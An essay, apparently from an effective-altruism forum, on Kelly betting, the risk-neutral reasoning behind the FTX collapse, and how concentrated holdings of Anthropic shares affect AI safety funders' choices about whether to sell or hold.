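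The economist Paul Samuelson had raised the same objection decades earlier. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011), he attacked the idea that a long enough series of bets makes the Kelly rule nearly optimal for everyone. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he granted that someone who follows the rule will almost surely end up richer than he will, but he preferred to act on his own tastes for risk. Ziemba, a finance professor who exchanged letters with Samuelson about the rule, defends it in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), but calls the objections theoretically correct.

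Over many bets, the Kelly rule maximises the growth rate of wealth and, to a close approximation, median wealth (the amount that half of bettors would exceed), but not mean wealth. A donor for whom the billionth dollar does as much good as the first can therefore accept all of Kelly's mathematics and still bet everything. The median isn't obviously a better target than the mean, because, as Demski notes, someone who looks only at the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The weak premise in Bankman-Fried's argument was that the good done by donations rises linearly with the amount given, when in fact donations have diminishing returns. Demski recommends working backwards from your reaction to such bets. If betting everything until you lose it seems crazy to you, you probably don't value money linearly.

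Demski was answering SimonM's *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, but the two disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. SimonM said he had never meant to prove that everyone should follow the Kelly rule. He thought it was a useful heuristic for people who don't know their own utility function, which is nearly everyone.

Whether winnings compound also matters. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) discusses a coin-flip bet, devised by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in which the stake grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails, for an average gain of 5%. Someone who keeps betting the whole sum loses 10% over each pair of one head and one tail, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, while someone who places equal stakes on many separate coins at once can count on a gain close to 5%. A donor who stakes an endowment repeatedly is like the first bettor, and many small donors taking unrelated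 gambles are together like the second. Whether a single flip is worth taking depends on further assumptions.

People seem to notice this difference without being taught it. In the experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, subjects chose roughly as if their utility were logarithmic when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and linear when gains and losses were added to it.

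### When betting everything is right

Imagine a village where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. A pharmacist will cure one randomly chosen resident for each gold coin, and you have one coin. He also offers a bet, which you can repeat as often as you like, that has a 51% chance of doubling all your money. Otherwise you lose everything. If you buy one cure now, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If you keep playing until you have 1,024 coins or none, each has a 1 in 840 chance. Every resident is better off if you play, although the village will almost certainly get no cures.

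In this village the value of money is linear, because each coin saves one life. You also know the odds exactly, you give up only the one cure you could have bought if you lose, and the pharmacist accepts only all-in bets. If he let you bet one coin at a time for as long as you wanted, you would have about a 4% chance of reaching 1,024 coins, and would save 40 people on average rather than 1.2. If you could also divide the coins, you could bet the Kelly fraction and, given enough time, would almost certainly save the whole village. Even a donor who values every life equally should bet cautiously when there is a fixed target and plenty of time to reach it.

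With only ten rounds before the parasite kills everyone, betting everything would again save the most people on average. Some people in AI safety see their own position similarly. *Local memes against geometric rationality* observes that people who think the world is ending have trouble justifying a rule that optimises for long-run outcomes, since few rounds of betting may be left. This weakens the argument from growth, but a donor with logarithmic utility should stake the Kelly fraction even on a single bet. The value of each extra dollar also falls faster when a field has to spend its money within a few years. Short timelines therefore don't justify betting everything unless the donor could use the winnings nearly as well as the first dollar.

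The least realistic assumption here is that the bettor knows the odds. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* defends betting everything in a game where the edge is huge and certain, but warns that more realistic settings call for something closer to ordinary caution.

### What happens when the edge is smaller than you think

Suppose a gambler believes that an even-money coin wins 60% of the time and stakes the Kelly fraction of 20%. If the true probability is 55%, the right stake is 10%, so the gambler is betting twice as much as the rule recommends. The growth rate is then

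0.55 ln(1.2) + 0.45 ln(0.8) = −0.0001

which is almost exactly zero. The gambler still has an edge of 10% on every bet and typically makes nothing from it. The table shows the median result of starting with $100 and making 100 bets, for the full Kelly stake and for half of it.

| True chance of winning | Staking 20% each time | Staking 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (as believed) | $749 | $450 |
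| 55% | $99 | $165 |
| 53% | $44 | $110 |
| 51% | $19 | $74 |

When edges are small, betting half the Kelly fraction gives up only about a quarter of the growth, while betting double the fraction gives up all of it. Someone unsure of their edge should therefore lean towards betting too little. Many gamblers do this by staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount, often half, which is called fractional Kelly.

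Their second reason is that full Kelly betting produces large swings even when the odds are known. Downey notes in *Why fractional Kelly?* that a full Kelly bettor has a 50% chance of falling to half the starting money at some point. He also passes on Mowshowitz's warning that full Kelly is correct only if you know your edge and can handle the swings, and that you meet neither condition.

Ziemba describes a simulation that shows the trade-off. Each of 1,000 imaginary investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, all with exactly known odds and an edge of 14%. The full Kelly bettors finished with a median of $17,269, compared with $8,043 for those who bet half as much. But 13% of the full Kelly bettors failed to finish ahead, compared with about 5% of the half Kelly bettors. The unluckiest full Kelly bettor ended with $18, a loss of more than 98%.

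In a market, the bettor also has to ask why somebody is willing to take the other side. The people most eager to accept a bet are often those who know something the bettor doesn't, which economists call adverse selection. In *Never Go Full Kelly*, SimonM recommends shrinking the stake according to how much the bettor knows relative to the other party, on top of a reduction for uncertainty about the edge. In the comments, he and Demski discuss how betting half Kelly is like trusting the market as much as one's own judgement. If a bettor believes an event has a 60% chance and the market price implies 50%, giving the two estimates equal weight produces 55%. The full Kelly stake at 55% is 10% of the bankroll, half the 20% stake at 60%.

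Some traders have little use for the formula. A commenter on SimonM's earlier post points out that many high-frequency traders exploit opportunities of limited size, so they couldn't bet twice as much if they had twice the capital. Their profits add up instead of compounding. Kelly also made an exception for a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value. Trading firms also commonly limit the size of each trader's positions, which limits the damage from one person's overconfidence.

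AI safety funders usually have no market price to average with their own probabilities, which are often guesses. By Trammell's reasoning about small donors, the bankroll that matters is the whole field's money. A donor who supplies 1% of that money and stakes it all on the 51% coin is betting less than the Kelly fraction. If twenty such donors back the same coin, they stake a fifth of the pool, which is ten times the Kelly fraction, and repeated bets of that size would typically shrink the pool.

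### How people size bets in experiments

The evidence on traders doesn't suggest that they are close to risk neutral about money. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) compared 54 people from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, mostly traders and brokers but also some clerks and exchange staff, with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and could stake any part of it on a gamble with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake. The expected profit was about 17 cents per dollar staked, and participants couldn't restake their winnings until a later part of the experiment. A risk-neutral participant would have staked all 100 units every time.

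Some participants chose a stake and saw the result in every round, while others committed to three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The professionals staked 45 units on average with frequent feedback and 75 with infrequent feedback. The students staked 51 and 62.5. Haigh and List had expected experience to reduce this effect, but it was stronger in the professionals. They attributed the effect to myopic loss aversion, in which people feel losses more than equal gains and see more losses when they check more often. The sums were small, with the median trader earning about $40, so caution about total wealth can't explain why participants didn't stake everything.

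Traders also behave this way at work. For *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) invited professional currency traders to test a new trading platform without telling them it was an experiment. Half saw prices every second and half every four hours. Those who saw prices every four hours put 33% more into the risky asset and made 53% higher profits. The higher profits are weak evidence of good judgement in general, because the researchers had designed the asset to rise and it rose far more than they expected. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Bathala 2005) found that traders at the Chicago exchange were highly loss averse in their actual trading, and that those who were losing went on to buy at higher prices and sell at lower ones.

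Other experiments have tested bet sizing more directly. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals. The experimenters told them the coin would land heads 60% of the time and they could keep whatever they ended with, up to a limit that turned out to be $250. The Kelly stake was 20% of their current money. Simulations showed that consistently betting 10% to 20% on heads gave about a 95% chance of reaching the limit.

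Only 21% of the players reached the maximum payout, and 28% went broke. Eighteen people bet their entire balance on a single flip, and two-thirds bet on tails at least once. The average stake was a sensible 15% of the player's balance, but players swung between betting too little and too much. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those still did poorly. Haghani and Dewey had the impression that participants would play better after a discussion of bet sizing, but they didn't rerun the game to check.

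These players knew their odds, but Haghani later ran a harder version in which new players had to estimate theirs. In *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich*, Haghani, White and Bell (2024) gave 118 young people with training in finance $50 each and showed them *Wall Street Journal* front pages a day early. The pages came from 15 real dates between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. Players could bet on the direction of stocks and bonds, and borrow to take positions of up to 50 times their capital in each.

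The players guessed the direction correctly 51.5% of the time. About 45% lost money and 16% went broke, mostly because they took huge positions on a very small edge. Players didn't bet more on days when they were more often right. The researchers calculated that if every player had borrowed a constant, moderate amount, the average return would have been 10% instead of 3%, and nobody would have gone broke.

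Five veteran traders also played, including a former senior trader at Jane Street. All made money, with a median gain of 60%. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Haghani and colleagues credit the result mainly to better bet sizing, though the traders also guessed the direction correctly 63% of the time. This is weak evidence that experience teaches bet sizing, because there were only five traders, they were chosen for their successful careers, and some may have remembered how markets moved on those days.

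## What the FTX collapse shows about risk-neutral reasoning

Bankman-Fried had also traded at Jane Street, but the experience didn't make him careful. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 after lending customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm he had founded. A year later a jury convicted him on seven counts, including fraud.

AI safety lost one of its largest funders within days. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its whole team resigned on 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. About $90 million in promised grants would go unpaid, according to a person familiar with the fund cited in Bloomberg News' *Sam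 Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, compared with the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on the field in all of 2023. The bankruptcy estate then sought some of the money back. Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The Alignment Research Center returned a $1.25 million grant, less expenses, because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, according to its *Funding from FTX* (2022). BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. The estate also sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI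 Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

### The case against the reasoning

Vipul Naik, a writer with some indirect links to Bankman-Fried's companies, argued in November 2022 that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks because he was trying, crudely, to maximise expected value as he saw it. Naik also argued that effective altruism, including advice from people at 80,000 Hours, gave Bankman-Fried part of his motive. He did not think that the movement encouraged dishonesty or that the collapse had refuted the basic arguments for taking risks with charitable money. Naik admitted that hearing Bankman-Fried speak had earlier nudged him towards taking more risk himself.

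In that talk to effective altruists at Stanford, Bankman-Fried told students who wanted to earn money and give it away that they were "almost certainly not being ambitious enough" if they thought they had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target. He said many of them should expect their median donation total to be about zero. He also told them that if a weird expected value calculation seems as if it can't be right but "kind of feels cool," it probably is right.

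Neither piece of advice follows from risk neutrality. A 60% chance of making $10 million is worth $6 million in expectation, and a 10% chance of $50 million is worth $5 million, so a risk-neutral student should take the safer path. The 30% rule rests on a guess that payoffs usually grow faster than the odds shrink. It also encourages overconfidence. Naik suspected that people who think they have a 30% chance usually have much less, and if the true chance is 10%, the project is worth a third of what they believe. Trusting the calculations that look too good has a similar flaw. Someone who makes rough estimates of many options and picks the highest will often pick the one they have overestimated most.

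Leaders of the movement had made milder versions of the argument. Will MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give it away, told the YouTuber Ali Abdaal that growing from three million subscribers to six million would hardly improve Abdaal's own life, but would roughly double the good his channel did, if it was doing good. MacAskill concluded that altruists have stronger reasons to scale up.

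Naik's most useful criticism is that if money for good causes has linear value, going bankrupt looks no worse than never having tried, since both mean donating nothing. That is roughly true for someone gambling with their own savings, but when a company holds other people's money, its failure can do more harm than its founder ever did good. Naik noticed that 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* did tell readers to limit their downsides, but that its backup plans covered only the reader's own finances, health and career, not customers, employees or charities that had come to depend on the reader's donations.

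Naik also asked why FTX, unlike most start-ups, never became more cautious as it grew. Founders of larger companies usually have more to lose and care about what they have built, and investors, customers and regulators watch them more closely. He thought that linear utility had weakened the founder's caution, since a favourable bet looked about as attractive with a $5 billion company as with a $5 million one. He blamed the lack of outside scrutiny mostly on the secrecy and novelty of the crypto business.

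### Risk neutrality in court

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, gave the most direct evidence of his attitude to risk. She testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and was comfortable with any risk that he thought had positive expected value (Guzman 2024, *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*). She also said he would accept a coin flip that would either destroy the world or make it at least twice as good (Axios, *It haunts me every day*).

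Suppose a coin flip doubles the world's value on heads and destroys the world on tails. If the world's value is now 1 and a destroyed world's is 0, flipping has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as not flipping. A person who is risk neutral about good done should therefore flip if heads would slightly more than double the world's value, and should flip again after every win. The chance that the world survives ten flips is 1 in 1,024. The declining value of money is not a reason to refuse, because the bet is directly about good done. People who care about consent can object that the bet risks the lives of billions of others who haven't agreed to it, but a sum of expected good doesn't account for that objection unless someone adds it.

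Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame her former boss. But her account fits what he had said publicly in his 2020 thread on bet sizing and his interview with Wiblin.

At the sentencing in March 2024, the defence used the same trait to ask for leniency. Bankman-Fried's lawyer said that he made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor answered that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the prosecutor. He read Ellison's testimony aloud and said that Bankman-Fried had weighed the cost of getting caught, discounted by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it. Kaplan remarked that expected value could also be called cost-benefit analysis, and Axios reports that he called this way of thinking a "leitmotif" of his judgment. He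 sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, partly to stop him from offending again.

Kaplan's remarks support Naik's first claim much more than his second. The judge had to predict what Bankman-Fried would do, and the source of the attitude didn't matter for that. Kaplan called it Bankman-Fried's "nature" and traced it back at least to Jane Street. That timing doesn't rule out effective altruism as a source, because MacAskill had already pitched Bankman-Fried on earning to give by then.

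### Would a better calculation have stopped him?

One reply is that Bankman-Fried committed fraud with other people's money, which no sound expected value calculation would recommend. Even *Risk neutrality in EA*, a critical piece, calls it a bit unfair to hold the movement directly responsible for the fraud. At least two decisions need explaining. Alameda took crypto positions that were too large, and Bankman-Fried covered its losses with customers' deposits. Risk neutrality could explain the first decision without explaining the second. Naik thought that Alameda, and then FTX, might have failed even if FTX had refused to bail Alameda out, but that depositors would probably have suffered much less.

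If Kaplan was right, however, Bankman-Fried also chose the fraud by expected value, so it matters whether the sum really comes out against it. Take an invented example. An owner whose firm is about to fail can gamble $8 billion of customers' money on a rescue, and success would preserve a $20 billion fortune for charity. If he counts failure as zero, the gamble is worthwhile at any odds. If he counts customers' losses dollar for dollar, he needs a probability of success p for which

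20p > 8(1 − p)

which means a chance of at least 29%. That is an improvement, but effective altruists generally believe that a well-chosen donation does much more good than the same dollar in a comfortable person's account. An owner who thinks it does ten times as much needs a chance of only about 4%.

So including the victims isn't enough to rule out the theft. The calculation also has to include the damage to trust, the chance of prison and the harm to everyone associated with the owner, and these have to be large. In FTX's case they were large. Grantees lost funding they had built plans around, which was also the main point of Wiblin's correction, and people associated the scandal with causes that had nothing to do with crypto. One reader of Naik's post thought that even a modest financial failure could do enormous harm if it made preventing existential risks unpopular. But these harms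 are the hardest to estimate, especially for someone who hopes to get away with a fraud. On Kaplan's account, Bankman-Fried treated punishment as just another possible loss to weigh, and thought he would probably avoid it.

Two months before the collapse, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described a general version of this problem in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that maximising anything means being willing to sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they can't define it, measure it or agree on what it is.

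Karnofsky expected people to answer that proper maximising would include honesty, since liars eventually lose everyone's trust. He mostly agreed, but doubted that anyone could make the argument compelling enough to persuade everybody. If 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory supports honesty and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the community would still be unusually untrustworthy. A good goal can therefore do harm when a movement spreads it widely, because some people will pursue it badly. This objection is stronger than the complaint that Bankman-Fried miscalculated, since it applies even if the correct calculation always favours honesty.

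In September 2022 Karnofsky was fairly reassuring. He thought most effective altruists avoided the danger because they were reasonable people with mixed values, who took jobs at organisations with unusual goals but otherwise lived much like anyone else. A commenter replied that the stronger pressure on the movement was towards moderation, since people want to be liked and don't want to seem weird. After the collapse Karnofsky said he would write most of the essay the same way but would make the part about effective altruists avoiding the danger less reassuring. The essay's warning deserves some credit because it came before the collapse. However, it didn't mention FTX, and it appeared during a contest for criticisms of effective altruism, when many other people were also predicting trouble.

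### Doctrine or personality

Nate Silver, who interviewed Bankman-Fried several times, puts more weight on his personal failings. He told Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" as well as willing to gamble everything, and that a bizarre cult of personality surrounded him. Silver said Bankman-Fried couldn't recognise that Bitcoin might fall and thought people who wouldn't risk ruining their lives were wimps. Being willing to gamble everything is more dangerous for someone who misjudges risk, because they may overestimate their edge, lose everything and be unable to recover.

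Bankman-Fried's dishonesty also matters here. White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Judge Kaplan found he had lied under oath at least three times, including when he claimed not to have known until autumn 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits. Risk neutrality about money doesn't require lying, and many cautious people lie too.

Naik accepted that personality probably explained a lot, and he tried to isolate the effect of the ideas by imagining Bankman-Fried without them. Without the pressure to be ambitious, Bankman-Fried might have stayed at Jane Street and given away part of his salary. Without the belief in linear utility, he might have left after Alameda's early success and donated the proceeds. Naik also suspected that, even by a proper expected value calculation, Bankman-Fried should have quit FTX once he had made enough to earmark a billion dollars for charity.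 Naik's account is plausible, but the same facts would fit someone who enjoyed enormous risks and looked for a philosophy to justify them.

His giving also raises doubt about how closely he followed the doctrine. *Risk neutrality in EA* argues that a risk-neutral donor who thinks value rises in proportion to money should give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, but the Future Fund listed about 200 recipients.

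The argument from the grants is weaker than it looks. A small charity can't use $100 million as well as its first $1 million, so a funder who is risk neutral about good done will still spread money across projects once the best ones have as much as they can use well. Other people also chose the grants. The spread does show that the fund didn't treat the value of money as constant within any one project. A founder who accepted that for each charity had less reason to assume that the value of money was constant across his whole fortune.

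### Why an exchange is a poor model for research

Some effective altruists accepted that attitudes to risk had contributed to the collapse but denied that the lesson applied to most of their work. Most research, media and charitable projects disappoint and a few succeed enormously, whereas a financial exchange usually makes steady profits and occasionally collapses. Because people judge risk largely from recent experience, they take too little of it in research, media and charity, where the typical result is worse than the average, and too much in running an exchange, where the typical result is better than the average.

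A simple example shows how misleading the second kind can be. Suppose a firm has a 99% chance each month of growing by 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. It has about a 55% chance of going five years without a loss, yet its expected value falls slightly each month, because 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999. Someone looking at its accounts after five good years would probably want to expand it.

The distinction is sound, and it means that the FTX warning doesn't apply to much of what AI safety funders do. If a $100,000 grant for an unusual research idea comes to nothing, the funder has usually lost only $100,000. But some charitable projects also carry a small chance of a very large loss, such as an organisation that employs hundreds of people on promised money, or one whose scandal would discredit a whole field. FTX is a relevant warning for those projects, even if they never trade in financial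 markets.

### How much one failure can teach

Bankman-Fried told students to expect failure, so failure by itself is weak evidence that his advice was wrong. Suppose a founder claims a 30% chance of success, and an adviser thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 30% or 10%. Failure has a 70% chance if the claim is accurate and a 90% chance if it is inflated. If the founder fails, the adviser's confidence that the claim was inflated should therefore rise only from 50% to 56%.

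The trial record is more informative than the bankruptcy because it contains evidence of how Bankman-Fried made his decisions. It shows that a person can sincerely hold these views, win praise for them from leaders of the movement and go on to do immense harm. The movement's own checks did not catch him. An investigation by the law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures commissioned but did not publish in full, found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Whatever his motives were, the case also confirms that a failed altruistic gamble can have a result worse than zero.

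The FTX collapse can't show how often risk-neutral reasoning leads to recklessness. Thousands of people heard the same advice about ambition and expected value, and hardly any of them built an exchange. Crypto firms also collapse for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy. Guzman noticed that while Kaplan was sentencing Bankman-Fried, a trial over another crypto collapse, worth $40 billion, was under way a few floors below. Measuring the effect of the ideas would require comparing founders who believed them with similar founders who didn't, which a single case doesn't allow.

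### The Anthropic stake and outcome bias

FTX's best-known investment, its stake in Anthropic, rose in value, which makes it harder to draw a simple lesson from the collapse. FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to New York Times figures in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, and $500 million of that went to Anthropic. By the time of the sentencing, the stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion. The estate had found buyers for about two-thirds of it at $884 million, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval, according to White. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Alameda had paid.

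Anthropic's shares have become far more valuable since then. The original stake would be worth $11 billion at a little over eight times the 2024 sale price, equal to all the losses that Kaplan attributed to the fraud. This rise in value does not show that Bankman-Fried was right and only needed more time.

Judging the purchase by how much the shares later rose would be outcome bias. Whether it was a good decision depends on what Bankman-Fried could have known at the time. A stake in a young AI company may well have had a high expected value, but it was hard to sell quickly, and FTX's customers could ask for their money on any day. An investor with spare capital could reasonably have bought the shares, but a firm that was short of its customers' deposits could not. Kaplan made a similar point when the defence argued that customers had lost nothing because the estate expected to repay them.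 He said that a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't earn a shorter sentence by paying it back.

The estate's decision to sell should be judged the same way. Its job was to repay creditors, and holding a large block of shares in one unprofitable start-up would have meant gambling with their money again, so a later rise in the price doesn't make the sale a mistake.

Hindsight can also make people who avoided FTX look more perceptive than they were. Our World in Data, a research publisher, turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund in 2022 after carrying out checks, and Bloomberg News called such decisions prescient. The organisation wouldn't say why it declined, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found a real problem or was lucky. Large investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had done far more extensive checks and still invested in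 FTX.

FTX's apparent success had been misleading people for some time before the collapse. Karnofsky later wrote that he had been coming to think Open Philanthropy should be less cautious, partly because people around FTX seemed to be doing well by trusting themselves and moving fast. He had also seen few immediate bad effects from the Future Fund's practice of letting many outsiders choose grants. But a firm with a small chance of ruin each month can look as successful as a safer one until it fails.

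## AI safety money tied to one company's shares

Four years after FTX failed, AI safety funders are again relying on the value of a single company. Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its founders, employees and early investors plan to give to AI safety, and by one rough estimate its shares make up well over half of longtermist donors' wealth. Like a gambler betting on a coin weighted in their favour, these donors have to decide how much to keep at risk, but they know much less about the odds.

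### How much money there is, and when it can move

Philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, by another rough estimate. About $1.2 billion of that comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The sums promised from Anthropic shares, for all causes together, are more than a hundred times as large. The table values them at the initial public offering (IPO) price of $83 a share, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

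| Source | Value at $83 a share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Holds its shares already, but has no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly locked up until about spring 2027 |
| The company's match for those pledges | $46 billion | Up to three shares for each one pledged |
| The founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding |

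Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion, nearly twice what philanthropists will give AI safety this year.

Most of this money will probably go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house, and that the fund might instead support traditional nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups or help workers displaced by AI. Founders and employees may also give to global health, animal welfare and politics. One set of quick guesses, covering founders, employees and outside investors, estimates that about 7% of the company's value will eventually fund good AI safety work. At the listing price, that is $105 billion, or more than 60 years of giving at the 2026 rate. But the estimate depends on how thousands of people will spend money that most of them can't access yet.

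Lock-up agreements bar Anthropic's insiders from selling many of their shares for a set period after its listing. The seven founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering for just under $2 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They may have to wait up to 365 days to sell the rest, though they should be able to sell some after about 180. Other insiders, including current and former employees, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Lock-ups on another 1.3 billion shares, from various holders, end on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and on 1.7 billion more after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Many employees still can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*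 (2026).

### The case for selling

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on a Thursday and closed at $87.64 the following Monday, their third day of trading, a fall of 21%. For a charity expecting a gift of 100,000 shares, the value of that gift would have dropped from $11.2 million to $8.8 million. Shares in chip and AI hardware companies also lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026. According to Pollard, high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia added to doubts in November about how much money there will be to give away.

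A single company can also decline and never recover. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. Only 4% of the companies produced the whole market's net gain. Anthropic may well belong to that 4%, but its shareholders can't be sure.

Trammell's argument about correlated risk applies especially strongly here, because donors who sold before a crash would be funding a field that was suddenly short of money. The Public Benefit Fund increases the field's exposure to Anthropic, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes puts the next trigger near $124.50 a share, 42% above the third day's close. Reaching it could roughly double the fund, so extra shares would go to charities only when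 the charities were already doing well.

The people most exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price may own no shares. In 2022, some people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations because the FTX Future Fund was giving so much, and a few months later a larger field was competing for only as much money as there had been before the fund. Charities now preparing for Anthropic's money know this history. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to grow quickly, but its president told Pollard that he felt only "cautious optimism." Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, said effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a charity with fifty donors who all work at Anthropic effectively has one funder, because their giving depends on the same company's shares.

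The comparison with FTX has limits. Anthropic has a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A grantee could therefore safely spend a gift it had received, but would still be in trouble if it had hired people in expectation of a gift that never came.

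Two practical objections to selling have weakened. The founders might have feared losing control, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's charter gives them a separate share with 50.1% of the general vote, so they can sell ordinary shares and keep that majority. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and an independent trust elects the rest. The second objection is that heavy selling could push the price down. One unstable estimate puts the cost to holders of selling a tenth of the company over six months at about 8%, less than the shares lost on their second day. MarketWatch expects newly unlocked shares to hold the price down for a year, but the prospectus lists the release dates, so buyers have probably allowed for some of this already.

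### The case for holding

Anthropic's employees, who know the company best, have mostly wanted to keep their shares. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, it let employees sell up to $6 billion worth, but buyers struggled to find sellers, according to Transformer. By November the valuation was about four times as high, though new shares account for part of the increase. Holding turned out very well, but treating the gain as proof that the decision was sound would be outcome bias.

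Whether it makes sense to keep holding Anthropic shares now depends on their expected return. By one rough guess, they are three to five times as risky as a broad index fund, so if the index has a yearly volatility of 14%, the shares have a volatility of 42% to 70%. If 70% of the field's money is in Anthropic and the field has logarithmic utility, that allocation is optimal under Merton's formula only if the stock is expected to beat safe assets by 12 to 34 percentage points a year.

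Some donors expect far more than that. One calculation puts Anthropic at just under 0.3% of the world's wealth today and assumes that it will hold 13% on average by the time superintelligence arrives. Even after the gain is halved to allow for new shares, an investor's portion of world wealth would grow about 22-fold. But anyone can buy the stock at the same price, so a donor who expects such returns is claiming that the market underprices it. The person who made the calculation still favours selling, arguing that a mix of other AI investments, bought partly with borrowed money, could do as well without adding to the field's largest exposure. An investor who borrows, though, can lose everything in a crash that an ordinary shareholder would survive.

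The other argument for holding is about when the money arrives. Mission-correlated investing means choosing investments that pay off when a donor's money can do the most good. If AI advances unexpectedly fast, safety work may become more urgent, and AI shares will probably be worth more too. A donor with those shares would be rich at the right moment. *When to diversify?* measures the benefit as if it were an extra return on the investment:

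extra return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of the good a dollar does

The extra return depends on the correlation between the investment's returns and the good that a dollar does, so it can be negative. It is negative for assets that other donors already hold in large amounts, because those assets pay out when the cause has plenty of money.

*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tries to estimate the benefit of holding shares that rise with AI progress. Its author compared the revenue of dozens of American industries with their share returns over about 40 years and found an average correlation of only 0.21. Chip stocks had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the S&P 500's. The author thought that even a carefully chosen set of AI stocks would have a correlation of at most about 0.5, and estimated the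 yearly volatility of AI progress at around 14%. If the value of safety work rises in proportion to AI progress, the formula gives Anthropic's shares an extra return of between 1 and 5 percentage points a year. That is worth having, but it is well below the 12 to 34 points needed to justify the concentration.

A simple model with two equally likely scenarios shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose the field has $100 billion. In four years, a dollar left in Anthropic becomes $2 if AI has moved fast, or 40 cents if AI has disappointed. A dollar invested elsewhere becomes $1.10 in both cases. With logarithmic utility, the value of the next dollar is the urgency of the work divided by the money the field has. The value of a dollar today is set to 1.

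| Field's money in Anthropic | Urgency if AI moves fast | Next dollar's value, AI fast | Next dollar's value, AI disappoints | Expected good from holding $1 | Expected good from selling $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unchanged | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 10% | Doubled | 1.68 | 0.97 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| 70% | Unchanged | 0.58 | 1.64 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| 70% | Doubled | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.54 |

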